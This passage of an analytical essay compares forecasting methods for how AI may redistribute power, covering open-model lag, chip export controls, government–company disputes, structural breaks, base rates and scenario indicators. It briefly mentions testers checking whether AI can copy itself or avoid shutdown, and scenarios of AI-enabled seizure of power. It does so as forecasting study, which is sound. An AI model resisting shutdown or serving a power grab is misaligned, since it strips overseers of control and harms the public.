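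A company could be well ahead of its rivals without public rankings showing it, because the top companies have stronger models that they have not released. *AI 2027* and Diplomacy both describe a growing gap between what companies use internally and what they sell.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. On its capability score, that gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open models are Chinese, so this is also a rough measure of China's lag. On 3 December, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public closed models and the best American open-weight model about six months behind.

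Other estimates of the lag are longer. *How far behind are open models* puts it at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The difference suggests that public tests overstate some models' abilities. According to Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind, so the recent gaps are at or below the low end of that range.

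Whichever measure is right, Chinese companies are less than a year behind, so Big AI's forecast that they would be more than a year behind by early 2027 looks wrong, while Take-off and *AI 2027* were close. RAND's Chinese surprise has not happened, but the experts who expected China to stay behind may not have expected it to stay so close. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored within three points of Claude Fable 5.

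The Centre for Future Generations team published five futures and left out any with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It chose futures with misuse because it thought they would be more useful to policymakers, not because it considered the others unlikely. It defined large-scale misuse as a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or a shift of more than 3% in an election result. No publicly known misuse of open models has come near the first two thresholds. A reader who treated the five futures as the full range of possibilities would therefore have missed the combination of open models and limited misuse that best describes what has happened so far.

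### Governments and AI companies

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a leading model off the market. An executive order that month set up a voluntary scheme giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The Commerce Department then used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions...* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

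The Pentagon dispute began when Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

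In selectorate theory's terms, a supplier that can refuse certain uses of its product is a little like an officer who can refuse an order. The government was trying to avoid depending on a company with that power. If it succeeds with every supplier, one possible check on its use of force will disappear. But unelected executives will gain influence over the army if companies can set any terms. The dispute is about contracts and is not evidence that anyone plans a coup.

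Congress has not passed a law on any of this. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models cause unintended harm to others.

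The current situation lies between RAND's first two futures. The government has more control than in the future where companies lead without meaningful regulation, but it has not taken over their compute or staff. Of the scenarios in the table, Take-off came closest, because in it the government presses companies to work with its security agencies without nationalising them. None of the table's dated claims resembles a government fighting one of its own leading AI companies in court. No pause like the one in Diplomacy has happened. The secret state project in Arms race can't be ruled out, because it is still hidden at this point in the story.

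### Access to chips

In 2023 Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI "lacks obvious inputs that could be regulated and controlled". Chips have turned out to be such an input. Under US export controls, Chinese companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

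Big AI, Arms race and *AI 2027* all correctly assumed that controls would keep China short of chips. But in Big AI the shortage puts Chinese companies more than a year behind, and so far it has not. In Take-off, a Chinese company makes up for much of the shortage by getting more out of each chip, which is closer to what has happened. Smuggled and rented chips may also have helped, so it is unclear how well China would do if the controls worked fully.

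The new rule may provide a better test. *The Business Times* reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. Suppose each new model is three months behind the frontier at release and falls further behind until the next one. The average lag would then be six months with a release every six months, and nine months with a release every year. If the rule is hard to evade, evidence that the controls are working should therefore begin to show in 2027.

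### Predictions that nobody can test yet

None of these four measures counts how many people a ruler needs. The closest evidence concerns exclusive access, one of Forethought's three risks. For almost three weeks in June, the US government kept two of the best models off the market, and when Gemini 4 Carbon took first place in October, only selected users could try it. Both cases are mild, but an observer could track how long such restrictions last and who has access in the meantime. For the other two risks, it would help to know how many soldiers and officials machines replace, and how many separate people can give those machines orders.

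Power transition theory will take longer to test. If AI changes China's growth relative to America's by a percentage point a year, exchange rate swings and ordinary recessions could hide the effect for several years. One rivalry that stays peaceful also provides little evidence for or against a theory about wars between great powers. RAND's four futures have no dates, so events in a single year can make one of them look closer without proving the others wrong.

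The one-factor model makes a sharper prediction, that the leader's advantage will grow as AI automates more AI research, but its starting condition has not been met. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI was making AI progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, which is well short of automating most of the research. If Chinese models are still only a few months behind after AI does most of the research at the leading American companies, the model's main assumption will have failed. A growing gap in 2027 would be harder to interpret, because tighter chip controls would also widen the gap, even if AI were not speeding up its own development.

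## How can a simple model and a scenario be used together?

A forecaster can rely on a simple model while the conditions it depends on hold, and use a scenario to work out what might follow if they change, though it is hard to know when they have changed.

### When a simple model should lose its authority

The clearest case is a structural break. *Seeing into the Future* (Castle and Hendry, 2019) studies one kind, the location shift, which is a sudden change in the average level of something. A correct causal model forecasts better than a rule that ignores causes in a stable system, but it can do worse after a location shift because most models forecast a return to the old average. Forecasts of American output were wrong in this way from the start of the 2008 recession until near its lowest point.

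Suppose a quantity has always averaged 10 and jumps permanently to 16. A model that forecasts a return halfway to the old average each year will miss the jump and then keep forecasting 13. A forecast of "no change" will also miss the jump but will be right from then on. Over five years, starting with the year of the jump, the model's squared errors add up to 72 and those of "no change" to 36. Castle and Hendry conclude that after such shifts, a model's forecasting record is weak evidence of how close the model is to the truth.

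A model also has weaker support when its key variable moves outside the range of past cases. In the square-root example of selectorate theory, a ruler with 100 supporters spends 50% of the budget on public goods, and one with 1,000 spends 91%. Extending a straight line through those two points gives 46% for a ruler with ten supporters. The theory's formula gives 9%, and nobody could tell from data on the larger coalitions alone which figure is right.

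The actors can also change. Power transition theory is about states, each with its own territory, army and economy, and has no rule for counting the power of an AI company. A company might add to its home country's strength or, if it is fighting its own government in court, partly offset it. According to Convergence Analysis, a research group, a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield varies whether the leading AI developers are companies or states, and whether they compete or cooperate.

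A model in any of these situations may still be right, but its past accuracy is no longer much evidence that it is.

### How forecast errors reveal a break

People often predict breaks that never happen and miss real ones. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters expected too much change in green technology and too little in AI. Castle and Hendry know of no method that protects a forecast against later shifts. Base rates can shift too. Hendry and Pretis point out in *All Change!* (2016) that a once-in-a-century event can start to happen once a decade.

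A run of errors is more reliable evidence of change than a single error. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes a measure called surprise loss, which is a model's error on a new forecast minus its average error on the cases used to build it. If the average squared error was 1 and the latest forecasts have squared errors of 1.3, 4 and 5, the surprise losses are 0.3, 3 and 4. The first is unremarkable, since models almost always do a little worse on new cases, but the other two suggest that something has changed.

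The direction of the errors also helps. If a sound model is equally likely to be too high or too low, it would miss on the same side eight times in a row less than 1% of the time. Someone who forecasts monthly could notice this within a year, but eight forecasts of great-power transitions could take centuries to check. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) warns that a test can miss a break if it needs the errors to persist for half the record. Two breaks in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average.

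After finding a break, a forecaster still has to decide whether to use the average from before it or the average from after it. With 40 observations from before the break and three from after, the better choice depends on the size of the shift. If the level has shifted by half a standard deviation, the old average has an expected squared error of about 0.28 times the variance and the new one 0.33, so ignoring the break is better. If the shift is four times as large, the old average's error rises to about 4 times the variance, while the new one's is still 0.33. *Fast Forecasting of Unstable Data Streams for On-Demand Service Platforms* (2023) makes the same point about real forecasting systems, where the date and size of the break are also uncertain.

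How much accuracy a forecasting method loses after a sudden break also depends on how much history it uses. *SynForecast* (2026) inserted the same sudden jump into 300 artificial monthly series and compared three methods. One that repeated last year's value for each month lost accuracy only if the jump fell within the last year. A neural network that saw only the last 18 months was hardly affected by jumps before that window but did badly after jumps within it. A statistical method fitted to the whole history lost a little accuracy from any jump at least six months old.

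### Starting from the base rate

One way to combine the two approaches is to start with a base rate and use a scenario only for reasons to move away from it. Suppose 2% of established democracies have lost free elections in a typical decade (an invented figure). A scenario in which a president fills the army with obedient AI systems is a reason to raise the estimate, but only for what the past cases leave out. Those cases already include presidents with loyal armies. The new factor is that AI leaves fewer people who could refuse an order, so a forecaster who adjusts for the whole scenario will count part of the danger twice.

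*A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020) reports that the best forecasters in the IARPA tournament worked in roughly this way. They looked up how often similar events had happened, adjusted for what was unusual about the case, and kept updating. But these people might have done well with any method. The Good Judgment Project's training experiments are better evidence for using base rates, because lessons on probability helped more than lessons on building scenarios. The lessons took less than an hour a year (Collins, *Better forecasting*). The comparison does not show whether people who used both methods would do better than those who relied on probability alone.

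The evidence for combining models with each other is firmer. In Castle and Hendry's simulations of systems with location shifts, an average of three forecasts often came close to the lowest error of any method. The average included an economic model, a rule that adapts quickly to shifts, and a simple extrapolation from the latest value, but no scenario.

### Splitting the question into branches

A forecaster can also split the question by whether a break happens. Suppose a fast AI takeoff, in which AI rapidly improves itself, has a 30% chance. Some outcome, such as one company gaining more power than most governments, is 25% likely if the takeoff happens and 3% likely if it does not. The total is

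0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × 3% = 7.5% + 2.1% = 9.6%

The base rate is a check on this total, but it is a better check on the 3% estimate for a world without a takeoff, because the past cases behind it had no takeoff either. If the base rate is 2%, the forecaster should be able to explain why the risk without a takeoff is higher than it was in the past. The scenario helps estimate the 25% risk given a takeoff, for which no past cases exist. It is a mistake to report that 25% as the overall forecast because the story about the takeoff is convincing.

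More than three-quarters of the total comes from the takeoff branch, so that is where further work would matter most. Here is how the total changes if the ordinary branch stays at 3%:

| Chance of a fast takeoff | Outcome 10% likely after takeoff | 25% likely | 50% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| 30% | 5.1% | 9.6% | 17.1% |
| 50% | 6.5% | 14.0% | 26.5% |

Two people can agree on everything except these two numbers and still reach forecasts that differ by a factor of seven.

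The branches must cover every possibility without overlapping, and most published scenarios do not. The five futures in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK Government Office for Science, are not mutually exclusive, and the office expects the real future to include elements of each, so adding up their probabilities would make no sense. The number of branches also grows quickly. Convergence Analysis cites a paper by Kilian and colleagues with 14 uncertain features of AI's future, which can combine in more than 15 million ways. The researchers used expert forecasts and a computer to reduce these to four.

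There appears to be no scored test of whether forecasts built from branches beat a single direct estimate on questions about power. The mail-volume experiments are encouraging, but people know much less about the aftermath of an AI takeoff than about mail.

### Watching for signs

Forecasters can also use scenarios to decide what to look for. If an outcome has a 10% chance, the odds are 1 to 9. If forecasters then see an indicator that is three times as likely to appear when the outcome is coming as when it isn't, the odds rise to 3 to 9, or 25%.

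The estimate should also change if the indicator does not appear. If the indicator has a 60% chance of appearing when the outcome is coming and a 20% chance otherwise, its absence should lower the estimate from 10% to about 5%. The two possible revised estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average to the original 10%, so it is a mistake to plan to raise the estimate if the indicator appears but leave it unchanged if it does not.

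A second indicator of the same strength would raise a 25% probability to 50%, but only if it adds separate information. Rising AI revenue and rising spending on data centres probably share a cause, so seeing both may be little better than seeing one. An indicator that both sides of a debate expect is not evidence for either side. For this reason, much of what *AI 2027* got right about 2025 was weak evidence for its ending.

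Scoblic and Tetlock propose connecting scenarios and forecasts systematically, through clusters of short-run questions. They consider scenarios too broad to guide policy and single forecasts too narrow. Their example uses four RAND scenarios for China in 2050, from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". Signs of a triumphant China might include taking Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, by the end of 2020, or economic growth above 10% in 2023.

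Intelligence agencies have long kept lists of warning signs, but Scoblic and Tetlock see advantages in forecastable questions. Each question must be worded precisely enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant, so nobody can reinterpret the sign later. A varied set of questions keeps one dramatic event from determining the overall assessment. Because forecasters give probabilities, a rising probability can serve as a warning before the event happens.

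The example also shows that a scenario's missed events can be weak evidence against its outcome when those events were unlikely anyway. China did not take the island in 2020, and its economy grew by about 5% in 2023, as most people had expected. If growth above 10% had a 10% chance if China were heading for triumph and a 1% chance otherwise, its absence would lower a 25% estimate of triumph only to about 23%.

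### The first attempt at question clusters

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, tried a simplified version at Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University. They wrote three scenarios for 2025 that differed in the level of tension between the United States and China and in how well the AI industry did. They broke each scenario into predictors, such as rising tensions, and chose measurable signs of each, such as falling trade. Then they compared a crowd's forecasts with a projection of the past trend.

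The crowd expected trade between the two countries to reach $505 billion in 2021, $142 billion below the trend, and Page and colleagues counted this as a sign of rising tensions. Trade in goods actually came to about $656 billion, so on this measure, one of 11, the simple rule of extending the trend was more accurate than the crowd. Even a forecast of no change from 2019, when trade was $560 billion, would have been closer. Trade was also a poor sign of tension, since relations between the governments did not improve that year.

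The scenarios themselves look better. In one, the AI industry booms, tensions with China rise, and deep divisions open between the industry and the Defense Department. The boom and the tensions with China describe 2025 well, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon resembles the divisions. However, Foretell's early crowd forecasts put this scenario roughly level with one in which the AI industry declines.

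RAND later ran the programme and has now closed it. RAND's archive holds 298 scored questions and ranks the forecasters on how well they answered them, but there appears to be no published test of whether the clusters pointed to the right scenarios. RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus have since published a similar method, which Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman describe as exploratory in *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*.

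### What would change people's minds about AI?

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether such indicators could settle disagreements. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, it brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. They discussed the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds.

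The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. One of the best indicators they found was whether independent testers would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself or avoiding shutdown. Judging by the participants' own answers, learning the result would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

The arithmetic of updating helps to explain this. Evidence that is three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't would move a sceptic from 0.12% to 0.36% and a worried person from 20% to 43%. Both would respond to the evidence in the same way, but they would end up further apart in percentage points. To reach 20%, the sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming.

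The two groups also started from different simple rules. Sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group reasoned that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones extinct, and was more willing to trust arguments with several steps. So they disagreed partly over which reference class to use and partly over how far to trust a scenario. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* adds that people who disagree often think about the world in different terms, which a list of shared questions may not capture.

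In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for more informative forecasting questions. They interviewed 24 people, mostly AI experts, about which events would change their estimates of the risk of extinction, and wrote 75 questions based on the interviews. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimates. The questions that would be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

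One of the most informative questions, and one directly about power, is whether AI systems in any country will cause certain kinds of serious harm by 2030, such as preventing at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election or freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for more than a year.

"Informative" here means that the forecasters expected to change their minds a lot, not that doing so would make them more accurate. McCaslin and colleagues can begin to check in 2030 whether people update as they said they would, but it will take much longer to check whether the updates were right.

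### Testing a policy by telling a story

AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) instead uses scenarios to test policy proposals. It recommends that anyone proposing a policy write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better, and keep asking what happens next. "Beat China in the race to human-level AI", for instance, doesn't specify what the winner would do in the year before China caught up.

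The project applied the method to its own plan, in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development. While writing the story, the project's staff realised that neither country could check whether the other was complying, because much of the necessary technology did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and also changed their current policy priorities.

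Structural theories can help with this kind of test. The AI Futures Project recommends asking whether every actor in the story has already done whatever best serves its interests. Selectorate theory makes that question more specific: would the few people who keep this ruler in power accept the agreement? A reader objected that leaders such as Donald Trump do not reliably pursue their country's interests. Selectorate theory partly addresses this objection because it assumes that leaders try to stay in office.

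The project acknowledges that writing a detailed story can make the writers overconfident, and it recommends policies that would work in many futures. It also says that a bad policy can pass the test. The example of the missing technology is evidence that the test can expose a gap in a plan, but nobody has measured whether policies that go through it turn out better than those that do not.

### Judging scenarios by the decisions they improve

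Some researchers think accuracy is the wrong standard for scenarios. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND reject the question "What will the future bring?" as unanswerable, according to Urenio Watch's *New Methods for Quantitative, Long-Term Policy Analysis* (2006). They combine scenarios with quantitative methods to study the long-term consequences of what people do today.

On this view, a forecaster often needs only a rough probability. For example, a government might be choosing between two policies. The first is worth 10 if AI progress is gradual and −50 if there is a fast takeoff. The second is worth 6 in the gradual case and 5 in the fast one. The second is better if the chance of a fast takeoff is above about 7%. Advisers who put that chance at 10% and 30% would both recommend the second policy, so they don't need to settle their disagreement, while one who puts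 it at 2% should recommend the first. The scenarios supply the values, and the forecast matters only if it could fall on either side of 7%.

This standard is reasonable, but scenarios have not clearly met it. Scoblic and Tetlock note that forecasters see no consistent evidence for the claimed benefits of scenario planning. But fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study that found policymakers had essentially ignored the forecasts from two US government tournaments. Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting* (2026) reports that Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute has suggested starting from the questions policymakers care about.

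A direct test would be to give similar teams the same decision, with some using base rates, some using scenarios and some using both, and to score the results once the consequences were known. That might take a few years for decisions about a supplier or a budget, but much longer for decisions about how AI will redistribute power.
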